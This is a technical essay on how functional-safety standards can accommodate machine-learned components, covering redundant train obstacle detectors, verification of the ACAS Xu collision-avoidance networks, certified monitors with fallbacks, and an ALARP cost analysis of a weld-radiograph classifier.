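As in aviation, only random hardware failures count against these numerical limits. Engineers have to control software mistakes, which the standards call systematic faults, through rigorous development. Adding a second relay gives good protection against random failures because two relays seldom fail in the same hour. But a second copy of the software contains the same systematic faults, so an input that makes one copy fail makes the other fail too. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults.

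By this definition, a trained network that fails to detect people in dark coats at dusk has a systematic fault. Rigorous development cannot make such faults negligible in trained networks, although the standards assume it does so in ordinary software.

### The left-or-right classifier

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Braband of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, proposes counting a network's errors as random failures instead. They argue that machine learning fits a function to data much as a statistician fits a line, so an assessor can treat its errors statistically and allot them part of the budget for random failures. IEC 61508 advises against artificial intelligence at SIL 2 and above. They read this as a warning about systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault, which would not apply to a network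 that only performs its function.

Their example is a classifier that measures one quantity for each object. It calls the object "left" if the value is at most z, and "right" if it is higher. Within each group, the quantity has a normal distribution. If calling a left object "right" is the dangerous error, its probability is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m and σ are the average and standard deviation of the left group. The developer knows these only from a training sample and therefore replaces each with a pessimistic upper confidence limit. Each limit has a probability γ of still being too low, so the classifier uses up α + 2γ of the budget. At SIL 1 the function may fail in one demand out of ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and split the algorithm's 0.05 into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

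The table below completes their calculation for SIL 1 and SIL 4, with the budget split in the same proportions. It gives the distance from the left group's average to the threshold, in standard deviations of the sample.

| Level | m and σ known exactly | 1,000 training objects | 30 training objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| SIL 4 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9 |

A higher threshold makes the dangerous error rarer but causes the classifier to call more right objects "left". With 30 training objects, a classifier that meets SIL 4 would be useless unless the two groups were very far apart. The Eurocode procedure similarly penalises small test series. Two of the printed formulas have the wrong sign and would move the groups' averages apart, making the classifier look safer than it is. The table follows the paper's text, which describes the limits correctly.

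Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known. They propose a slightly harder problem as a research challenge, in which the objects are points in a plane and the distribution is unknown. They conclude that if engineers cannot make a safety argument even for this case, at least some kinds of learned component cannot be used in safety functions.

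They also consider evidence from service, and quote 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. These figures are based on different standards, because at 95% confidence, 3 million hours demonstrate a rate of at most one failure per million hours, ten times better than the SIL 1 limit, while 300 million hours only just demonstrate the SIL 4 limit. Even so, 1,000 trains each running 5,000 hours a year would need 60 years to reach 300 million hours.

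Treating a network's errors as random makes sense for calculating an average error rate, as in the analysis of the sign detector. But it can be badly misleading when assessing redundancy, because two copies of a network miss the same obstacles, whereas two relays of the same type wear out at different times. So for a detector with several channels, the error rates of the individual channels are not enough to calculate the error rate of the whole detector.

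### Six channels and a published hazard rate

Peleska and colleagues use learned components only to perceive the train's surroundings. The signalling system keeps trains apart, and conventional software calculates stopping distances and applies the brakes. The design applies only to trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, because no reliable failure rates exist for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

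The detector has three modules with two channels each, and each channel has its own camera, processor and power supply. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. A further voter brakes the train as soon as the three modules disagree. Assuming the voters work, the train continues towards an obstacle without a warning only if all six channels miss it.

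According to Gleirscher and colleagues, published results suggest that neither kind of channel can yet miss fewer than 2% of obstacles, so they use 4% in their example. If misses are independent, a module misses 0.04², or 0.0016, of all obstacles. They assume that the train meets an obstacle or receives degraded images twice a day. The hazard rate for three modules is then

(2/24) · 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

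which is almost 300 times lower than the tolerable rate.

This result is arithmetically correct, but the paper's rate for a single module is not. The paper gives about 6 in 100,000 per hour, whereas 0.0016 · 2/24 is about 13 in 100,000. The printed figure would be roughly right if half of the daily events were obstacles and the other half were degraded images that the cameras always recognised as degraded. Both figures are hundreds of times above the tolerable rate, so a single module is inadequate.

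The detector misses fewer obstacles than a single channel would, but it raises more false alarms, because any one channel can stop the train. If each channel raised a false alarm once in 100 hours, the train would brake for no reason about once every 17 hours. Peleska and colleagues regard false alarms as a problem for availability, not safety, but an operator might well find such a train unusable.

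### Estimating what a channel misses

Gleirscher and colleagues propose measuring a channel's error rate with a test that also accounts for kinds of obstacle the network has never learned to recognise. They divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into clusters. Within a cluster, any image can be gradually changed into any other, and the network still classifies every image along the way as an obstacle. Testers then draw images at random from a large database until they have drawn at least one from every cluster. This is the coupon collector's problem. With ten equally common clusters, it takes about 29 draws on average, and many more if some clusters are rare.

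Next, the testers suppose that the network always misses one more group of obstacle images, which makes up a share p of the database. They keep drawing images until one from this group would almost certainly have appeared. If p were 1 in 1,000, for instance, 3,000 images would include at least one from the group with 95% probability. If none appears, any overlooked group is probably rarer than that. As a precaution, Peleska and colleagues add the largest plausible share for such a group to the measured error rate.

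A test of this size is practical because a single channel only has to achieve an error rate of a few per cent. But the test covers only what is in the database. If nobody has photographed an overturned trailer on the track, the sample will not contain one, however many images the testers draw. Using the same database for all six channels would leave the same gap in every test. Gleirscher and colleagues describe the method but report no measured error rates from it, so the 4% remains an assumption.

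### The effect of shared misses

Engineers often represent common-cause failures by a share β of each channel's failures that affects all channels at once. For two channels that each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is

P = β · p + ((1 − β) · p)²

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If they share 5% of their failures, the shared failures alone occur 5 times in 100,000 demands (0.05 · 0.001), which is fifty times as often.

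| Detector | No shared failures | 5% of failures shared by all channels |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, 1 failure in 1,000 each | 1 in a million | 5 in 100,000 |
| Three channels, 1 failure in 1,000 each | 1 in a billion | 5 in 100,000 |
| Two channels, 1 failure in 10,000 each | 1 in 100 million | 5 in a million |

A third channel gives almost no benefit once shared failures dominate. Making each channel ten times better helps, provided that shared failures also decrease.

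The train's detector can meet its safety target only if all six channels very rarely miss the same obstacle. With one obstacle every twelve hours, the detector as a whole can miss at most 1.2 obstacles in a million without exceeding the tolerable hazard rate of 1 in 10 million per hour. Each channel misses 40,000 in a million, so at most about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses can be shared by all six. If 5% were shared, the hazard rate would be about 1.7 in 10,000 per hour, or 1,700 times the tolerable rate.

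Channels can also fail together without sharing a flaw if some obstacles are harder to see than others, an effect that Littlewood and Strigini described for software. Suppose that every channel misses 1% of ordinary obstacles and 31% of difficult ones, such as people in dark clothing at night, and that one obstacle in ten is difficult. The average miss rate is still 4%. Even if the channels are independent for any given obstacle, all six miss 0.1 · 0.31⁶ of obstacles, or about 9 in 100,000. The hazard rate is then 74 times the tolerable rate, although every channel performs exactly as Gleirscher and colleagues assume.

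### Evidence that channels differ

Networks trained on similar data may struggle with the same obstacles. Their training images may come from the same lines in the same seasons, contain the same labelling mistakes, and lack the same kinds of object. Data on railway obstacles can be scarce. *Towards intelligent railway monitoring* (Mai, Eisentraut et al., 2026) used 2,003 images of iron bars, boulders, people, branches, canisters and barrels. Three networks trained only on this collection would have no examples of cars or cows, even if their structures were completely different. The paper's network reached an average balanced accuracy of 99.46%, but none of the six classes is an empty track. The figure therefore measures how well the network tells obstacles apart, and the remaining 0.54% is not a channel's miss rate.

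To check that two channels are independent, Gleirscher and colleagues propose identifying the pixels that led each channel to its decision. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two patterns of pixels are statistically related. In an example from Peleska and colleagues, one channel recognises a vehicle by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. Both papers infer that channels with independent reasons for their decisions also make independent errors. This does not follow, because darkness can hide the wheels and the grille at the same time.

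A more direct test would be to run both channels on the same images and count the obstacles that both miss, as Knight and Leveson counted joint failures among their 27 programs. If two channels each miss 4% of obstacles independently, they should jointly miss about 16 out of 10,000. In the example with difficult obstacles, they would jointly miss about 97, so a test of this size would easily reveal the dependence. Showing directly with 95% confidence that all six channels together meet the tolerable rate would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss.

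Conventional image processing is less likely than a second network to inherit gaps from the training data, but it can be much less accurate. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a related task, detecting that a train has run over something. The neural network had an average accuracy of 99.6%, while two methods with fixed thresholds reached 85% and 88.6%. If the conventional channel of an obstacle detector missed obstacles at similar error rates, 15% or 11.4%, adding it to a network would make misses only about seven to nine times rarer, even if the two channels failed independently.

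### What other sensors add

Sensors that work on different physical principles can remove causes of failure that all cameras share. Radar and lidar emit their own signals, so they work in the dark. Fog scatters lidar's laser light, as it does daylight, but radar's radio waves mostly pass through. Radar gives a coarser picture, however. An inductive loop, a coil buried in the road at a level crossing, detects the metal of a car in any weather but does not detect pedestrians. The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) finds that each of these sensors has advantages and trade-offs, and reviews ways of combining them.

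Even a mediocre sensor is valuable if its misses are unrelated to those of the cameras. Suppose the six cameras share 5% of their misses, and engineers add a radar that misses one obstacle in ten. The radar would reduce the hazard rate tenfold, whereas extra cameras with the same shared misses would hardly reduce it. Even with the radar, the rate would be about 170 times too high, so the cameras would also have to be more diverse.

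Heavy snow can disturb both a camera and a radar, and neither can detect a boulder beyond a bend, so Peleska and colleagues go too far in describing the two as independent from the outset. For bad weather, they rely on the cameras to detect when their images have become shapeless or full of noise, and the train then stops. That should work in dense fog, but in thin fog the images may still contain plenty of shapes when a person 300 metres away has become invisible.

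Several railway projects combine different sensors or test obstacle detection away from main lines. AutomatedTrain, a publicly funded German pilot, uses lidar, radar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors. The project aims to run trains unattended while they are being prepared for service or parked, according to *Fault detection isolation identification and recovery methods for perception systems*. ProRail's *Automatic Shunting* (2023) describes a Dutch trial of a self-driving freight locomotive with obstacle detection, which the infrastructure manager ProRail ran with Lineas and Alstom between 2020 and 2022. Shunting and parking are easier to start with than main-line running because trains move slowly and can stop within a short distance.

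Maps can also provide a second source of information, but they help mainly against false detections. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) reports simulations of a train that uses AI to detect signals in a shunting yard. A check that accepted signals only at their known positions prevented the train from reacting to false detections. The likelihood of dangerous situations still remained high, partly because the train could run past a signal that the AI had missed. Maps help even less with obstacles such as fallen trees, because they don't show where these are.

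### Five routes through the standards

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes five ways to reconcile a learned component with industrial and road-vehicle safety standards. It scores each from 0 to 3 on initial work, hardware cost, technical difficulty and work after retraining. A lower total means less work, hardware cost and difficulty, but it does not mean the design is safer.

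| Approach | What the developer must provide | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor | A separate system that detects danger and takes over | 7 |
| Redundancy | Three or more components with different designs | 11 |
| Assessed process | Evidence that every step of training followed a sound process | 7 |
| Measured failure rate | Test results that meet a limit for the required SIL | 5 |
| Proven in use | A long service record with unchanged software and hardware | 5 |

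Morikawa and Matsubara favour the assessed process and the measured failure rate because neither needs extra hardware. They concede that no existing technique for explaining a network's decisions covers everything an assessor would have to check. For the measured failure rate, they adapt a formula from a standard for safety sensors. The probability of an acceptable output must exceed

1 − L / D

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D the number of demands per hour. For the freight train, L/D is 10⁻⁷ divided by 1/12, which again gives 1.2 misses in a million obstacles. A channel that misses 4% is more than 30,000 times worse, so the train's designers need redundancy, the approach with the worst score. Proven in use has a good score, but every retraining would restart the service record.

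More recent standards have not replaced this calculation with a ready-made figure. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety and AI, but as a technical report it gives guidance and cannot impose requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to include requirements. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, developers should derive a learned component's targets from the vehicle's safety requirements.

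A safety monitor takes over the learned component's SIL, so the developer can treat the component as irrelevant to safety. Braband and Schäbe likewise recommend a simpler conventional system that checks every dangerous decision. This works well when the monitor can recognise danger from a few reliable measurements, such as speed and position. But a monitor for the train's obstacle detector would have to determine whether something is on the track, which is the task for which the designers chose a neural network.

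## Collision-avoidance networks: proof and a simpler backup

A train's obstacle detector must recognise danger in pictures, but a collision-avoidance system for aircraft receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed as numbers. Engineers can therefore define many dangerous situations as ranges of numbers, which gives them two further ways to control a learned component. They can prove that it never gives a particular wrong answer, or let a simpler, conventionally certified part overrule it.

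### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts, and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex*.

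Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Its inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

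Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient for the networks, because a network also gives advice for every situation between the tested ones, and some of that advice could be wrong.

### What a proof states

One of the ten properties they checked concerns an aircraft approaching head-on. It states that the network never answers "clear of conflict" when all of these conditions hold:

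- The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away (about 460 to 550 metres).
- It lies within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.
- Its heading is within 2.4 degrees of directly opposite.
- Both aircraft are flying at more than about 1,050 km/h.

The proof covers all of these infinitely many situations. It also doesn't depend on how often they occur, so it doesn't require an operational profile.

However, the proved range makes up only about one part in 40 million of the full range of inputs. At these speeds the aircraft also close the gap in less than a second, and a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 7 metres sideways in that time. The property is a useful check that the network has not learned something absurd, but it does not show that the aircraft will avoid each other. That would require a proof that an aircraft following the advice from further away stays clear, which Katz and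 colleagues leave to future work.

### How the solver rules out exceptions

The solver searches for a counterexample, an input within the stated ranges that produces the forbidden answer. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

The difficulty comes from the network's 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the solver knows which units are on (passing a number through) and which are off, the rest of the network is ordinary linear arithmetic, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can settle the question. Consider a toy network with one input x and two ReLUs:

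y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 2 when x lies between −1 and 2. Checking two cases is enough to cover every x in that range. If x is positive, only the first unit is on, so y = x, which is at most 2. If x is negative, only the second is on, so y = −x, which is at most 1.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The solver of Katz and colleagues avoids checking most of them. It lets a unit's input and output be inconsistent temporarily, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a unit into separate on and off cases only after repairing it five times. It also calculates the range of each unit's input. In the toy network, if x lies between 1 and 2, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so neither needs splitting. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle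 the rest. Checking the head-on property on 42 networks took just under eight hours, with about 1,240 splits per network.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" for a close head-on approach | 42 | Proved for all |
| A low score for "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no result for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in that situation | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
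| After "weak left" and with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| Never a strong turn with large vertical separation | 1 | No result |

The solver ran out of time on the last property, which covers every distance, direction and speed that its network accepts. The 35 violations in the third row were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property was too strict. The violation in the fourth row was a real discrepancy from the original table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network. An engineer therefore still has to judge whether a counterexample shows an error in the network or in the property.

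The solver can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and corrected the accumulated error when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

### Larger networks and narrower questions

Solvers have improved greatly since 2017. Researchers compare them in a yearly competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition still includes ACAS Xu. The original checks took from seconds to days, and the competition now allows solvers less than two minutes for each.

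| Network in the 2025 competition | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

These are the sizes of the problems set, and a tool scores nothing on a problem if it runs out of time. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. Some of the VGGNet16 problems change only one pixel of one picture, which probably leaves most of the units firmly on or off. The vision transformers are much smaller, but their proposers had to use fewer layers to make proofs feasible, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of pictures correctly.

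Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition awards 10 points for a right verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes problems with known answers to expose faulty tools. In their 2026 paper *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues wrote that current methods face a trade-off between scale and completeness, the ability to settle every question. They tested their own method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images.

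### Describing a pedestrian in pixels

In most of the competition's image problems, the proposer takes a photograph that the network classifies correctly and asks whether the classification stays the same when every pixel value may change by a small amount. For the vision transformers, each value may change by at most 1/255 of its range. The traffic-sign problems use three randomly chosen photographs for each of three networks. Proofs for all nine would show that the networks' answers are stable under small changes to those photographs, but not that the networks classify other photographs correctly.

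A developer would like to prove something broader, such as "if there is a pedestrian ahead, the network reports one". The second half is easy to write as a condition on the network's scores. The first half would have to be a condition on about 150,000 pixel values that is true for every picture of a pedestrian and false for every other picture, and nobody knows how to write such a condition. In ACAS Xu, by contrast, "an aircraft is straight ahead" can be written as a range of angles.

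Some researchers get around this by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one of the competition's problems, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a camera picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The solver checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator across a range of all five inputs. Another problem uses the same setup for the camera of a taxiing aircraft.

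This turns a question about pixels into one about a few meaningful quantities, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. That generator is itself a learned component, so the proof does not cover conditions missing from the generator's training pictures.

### A certified monitor and fallback

Engineers can also leave the learned component unproved and limit what it can do. ASTM International, a standards organisation, covers this arrangement for aircraft in its standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). The standard applies to any "complex function", meaning one that has not gone through the usual aviation assurance, and surrounds it with four assured parts:

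- An input manager checks the sensor data for consistency.
- A safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both for misbehaviour.
- A switch passes on the commands of whichever function the monitor selects.
- A recovery function, the fallback, brings the aircraft to a safe state or keeps it there.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues worked on the 2021 edition and describe it in *ASTM F3269*, which traces the idea to a 1998 proposal for control systems. The fallback may perform worse than the complex function, but it must be safe wherever the complex function operates. Designers check that a suitable monitor and fallback exist at every point in the intended operating conditions. Where either is missing, they must develop one or forbid operation there.

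The monitor, the switch and the fallback need the assurance level that the task demands. If a wrong autopilot command could be catastrophic, they must meet level A, but the learned autopilot does not have to. This could make it possible to certify functions that aviation's draft standard on machine learning excludes, since that standard covers nothing above level C. The developer can also retrain the autopilot without repeating most of the certification.

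One example in the standard is an unmanned cargo aircraft studied by the German Aerospace Center. To keep the aircraft from flying over populated land, a monitor compares its position with a permitted area and ends the flight if the aircraft leaves that area. The designers don't have to list the ways the autopilot might go wrong, because the monitor detects the aircraft leaving the area whether the cause is a software fault, an odd sensor reading or a badly trained network.

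Instead of relying on a proof, designers could use a monitor to enforce ACAS Xu's head-on rule in flight. The fallback would be much harder to design than the cargo aircraft's, because it has to choose a direction to turn, and the wrong one could cause a collision. The cargo aircraft can come down almost anywhere in an empty area.

### Multiplying two failure rates

With a monitor and fallback, an accident requires two things to go wrong:

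P(accident) = P(component errs) × P(monitor or fallback fails, given that error)

Two parts of modest reliability can make a fairly reliable system. If the component errs once in 1,000 demands and the monitor or fallback fails to handle one error in 100, the system fails once in 100,000 demands.

The second probability applies only to situations in which the component has erred, and these may also be hard for the monitor. Suppose one demand in 100 occurs in fog. The component errs in 5% of those demands and in 0.05% of the others, or about 1 in 1,000 overall. The monitor misses 60% of errors in fog and 0.4% otherwise, so a tester who created errors at random in all weathers would find it missing about 1 in 100. But half of the component's errors occur in fog, where the monitor misses most of them, so the system fails about 30 times in 100,000 demands, thirty times as often as multiplying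 the two averages suggests. The second camera added to the train's obstacle detector had the same weakness.

Measuring the second probability takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most one real error in 100, a tester needs to see it catch about 300 errors without a miss. A component that errs once in 1,000 demands produces 300 errors in about 300,000 demands. Directly demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for the whole system takes the same number of failure-free demands, so dividing the system into two parts saves no testing by itself. The division helps if the tester can create realistic errors on purpose, or if the monitor is simple enough for engineers to establish its reliability another way. The cargo aircraft's monitor only has to compare a position with a map.

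### Detecting unfamiliar signs in a vehicle platoon

When no simple measurement reveals an error, a monitor can check for unfamiliar inputs. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) test this in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* by simulating a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one at a short distance. A neural network trained on German traffic signs reads the speed limit, and a method called SafeML checks its inputs for distribution shift.

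SafeML compares the colours of the new image with those of the training images for the sign the network predicted. It calculates the Wasserstein distance separately for red, green and blue. This distance measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. SafeML then uses repeated random sampling to estimate how likely such a distance would be for a familiar image. If this probability is below 1%, it flags the image as unfamiliar.

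A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines the flag with the speed limit the neural network read, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensors. It calculates a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the critical state, the vehicle stops relying on the sign and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

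In one test, the neural network read a 30 km/h sign as 60 while the vehicle was travelling at 40. Without a flag, "fully safe" would have been the most likely state, at 42%. SafeML flagged the image, which reduced that probability to 2% and raised "critical ML failure" to 54%. The published tests produce only four different results:

| SafeML | Speed compared with the limit read | Fully safe | Critical ML failure | Most likely state |
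|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | At or below | 42% | 4% | Fully safe |
| No flag | Above | 10% | 4% | Elevated risk |
| Flag | At or below | 2% | 54% | Critical ML failure |
| Flag | Above | 3% | 42% | Critical ML failure |

Whenever a flag was raised, the critical state became the most likely one, so a simple switch would have triggered the fallback in the same cases. The Bayesian network might be more useful when distances and sensor quality vary, but Arshadizadeh and colleagues kept both constant.

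Their ten tests with SafeML include two false alarms, in which the neural network had read the sign correctly. They consider these harmless because the fallback is safe, and they admit that SafeML sometimes misses an error. But they report no rate for either kind of mistake, so an engineer cannot assign the monitor a value in the multiplication. The rule for raising a flag is also unclear. Under their formula, one unusual colour is enough, but they also write that all three must be unusual.

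SafeML is probably best at detecting changes in lighting. One of the flagged images was very dark and partly hidden. However, signs for 60 and 80 km/h contain almost the same amounts of red, white and black, so comparing colours alone could hardly reveal that the network had confused them in good light.

### Proof, fallback and partial factor

A partial factor leaves a small probability of failure over all the loads a beam may carry, whereas a proof removes the failure probability for one property over a stated range and leaves it unknown elsewhere. Proofs can be combined with tests. Suppose proofs rule out wrong advice in all but one encounter in 10,000, and tests show that the network errs in at most 1% of the remaining encounters. Wrong advice then occurs at most once in a million encounters. Demonstrating the 1% limit takes about 300 error-free tests in the unproved situations, whereas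 demonstrating one in a million by testing alone would take about 3 million. The engineer still needs the operational profile to know how often encounters fall outside the proved ranges.

With a monitor and fallback, engineers can use something very close to a partial factor. For example, a hypothetical cargo aircraft might need 80 metres on average to come down after the monitor reacts, with a standard deviation of 10 metres because of wind and delays. If the distance is normally distributed and the target β is 3.8, the monitor must react 118 metres (80 + 3.8 × 10) before the edge of the permitted area, which is a factor of about 1.5 on the average distance. The fallback then fails about 7 times in 100,000 activations.

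Engineers can measure the 80 metres and the 10 metres in repeated trials without the learned autopilot, and the autopilot's quality affects only how often the aircraft needs the fallback. The calculation requires knowing where the edge is, but an emergency brake, like the train, may have only its learned component to locate the obstacle.

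## Deciding case by case: reasonably practicable risk and safety cases

Under British workplace law, a company whose equipment endangers people must keep reducing the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers describe a risk reduced to this point as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The rule requires neither a measurable margin nor a fixed failure probability, so a regulator can apply it even to a camera that is the only means of locating an obstacle. The company can present its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

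### Gross disproportion

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, treats this as equivalent to reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and would excuse the owner only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

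In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure if the benefit exceeds the cost. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure unless

cost > D × benefit

where D is the point at which the disproportion becomes gross. HSE has no formula for D. Its rules of thumb go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

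Most companies never need to calculate whether a reduction in risk justifies its cost, because they can follow good practice that the regulator, HSE, already recognises. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument, or as a reason to fall below good practice. Learned components have little established practice to follow, so until it develops, developers will often have to compare risk and cost from first principles. HSE applies existing law to AI and plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27.

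The gross-disproportion test has critics. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim that predates the 1974 Act, and reports that Lord Mance criticised the test in a later case, *Baker*.

### A network that reads weld radiographs

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to a neural network that classifies X-ray images of welds. Three of the five authors are affiliated with HSE. Builders X-ray welds in pressure vessels and pipework because a defect can grow until the metal leaks or bursts. An inspector may need minutes to assess each image, while a network classifies it almost instantly.

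They define model risk as the expected consequence of incorrect or otherwise unhelpful outputs. With a limited number of cases, it is

R = Σ P(s) · P(o | s) · I(s, o)

where the sum runs over every true state s of a weld and every output o of the network. P(s) is how often the state occurs, P(o | s) is how often the network gives that output in that state, and I is the resulting cost. A network whose outputs nobody uses has no model risk, however inaccurate it is, so the analyst must first establish which decisions depend on it.

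The network distinguishes sound welds from three kinds of defect: cracking, porosity (small gas pockets) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not fill the joint. Di Francesco and colleagues compare three ways of working:

- An inspector reads every image and makes no mistakes.
- The network reads every image, and the company repairs whatever it reports.
- In a hybrid approach, the network reads every image, and the inspector checks those it labels as cracking or lack of penetration.

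An inspector costs £350 per image, and repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. About three quarters of failures are leaks costing around £50,000, and the rest are ruptures averaging £240,000, so the average failure costs £97,500. Missing a lack of penetration costs this full amount, missing a crack costs half of it, and missing porosity costs a tenth.

### Uncertain error rates

In a test on 246 radiographs, the network classified 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. It recognised all 60 welds with lack of penetration, but that does not prove that its miss rate is zero. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore describe the uncertain error rates with a Dirichlet distribution, which is standard for probabilities that add up to 1. Their starting assumption has the same effect on the average as adding one imaginary weld to the count for each of the four possible classifications. The estimated miss rate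 is then 3/68, or 4.4%, for cracks and 1/64, or 1.6%, for lack of penetration.

A miss rate of 4.4% adds about £2,150 to the expected cost of a cracked weld (0.044 × £48,750). The table gives the total expected cost per radiograph, including inspection, repair and failure.

| True state of the weld | Inspector only | Network only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
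| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The two porosity figures for the network are about 12% higher than the published test counts imply, but correcting them would not change which approach is cheapest.

The imaginary welds strongly affect the estimates for rare errors. They account for all £1,523 of the expected failure cost for lack of penetration, because the network missed no welds with that defect in the test. Starting with half an imaginary weld per answer, another common choice, would roughly halve that figure. A developer who wants to rely on such a result should report it under both assumptions. HSE expects this kind of sensitivity analysis from companies that argue against a safety measure.

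The hybrid approach is cheapest for sound welds because the inspector prevents many unnecessary repairs. But the inspector never sees the welds that the network classifies as sound, so the hybrid misses exactly as many defects as the network alone. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the hybrid is cheaper overall than the inspector alone when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. The network alone is never the cheapest.

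Di Francesco and colleagues use the same calculation to decide how much more testing to do. More testing is worth paying for only if it could change the choice of approach. For 100 radiographs that show lack of penetration, they value perfect knowledge of the error rates at £5,107, so a test that costs more is not worthwhile. For sound welds, they expect no benefit from further testing, because a better estimate is unlikely to change the choice.

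Part of the £5,107 seems to come from knowing in advance how much each failure would cost, which a company cannot learn by testing the network. With the failure cost fixed at its average, the same calculation gives about £3,300. A company also cannot choose a separate approach for each kind of defect, because it learns which defects the welds have only by inspecting them.

### The cheapest option and the law

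The paper treats model risk as ALARP once further verification would cost more than its benefit. This is the ordinary cost-benefit rule, with D equal to 1, which is weaker than the legal test. Suppose a company has 1,000 welds, 900 sound and 100 with defects split equally among the three kinds. The hybrid saves about £109,000 overall, after counting about £180,000 in expected failure costs from the defects it misses. Having the inspector read every image would avoid those failure costs for about £290,000 extra, or 1.6 times the benefit. Even with D equal to 2, the company would have to keep the inspector reading every image.

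The next table repeats the comparison with HSE's rules of thumb, treating the whole failure cost as harm to people.

| Factor D | Share of sound welds above which the hybrid is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 98% |

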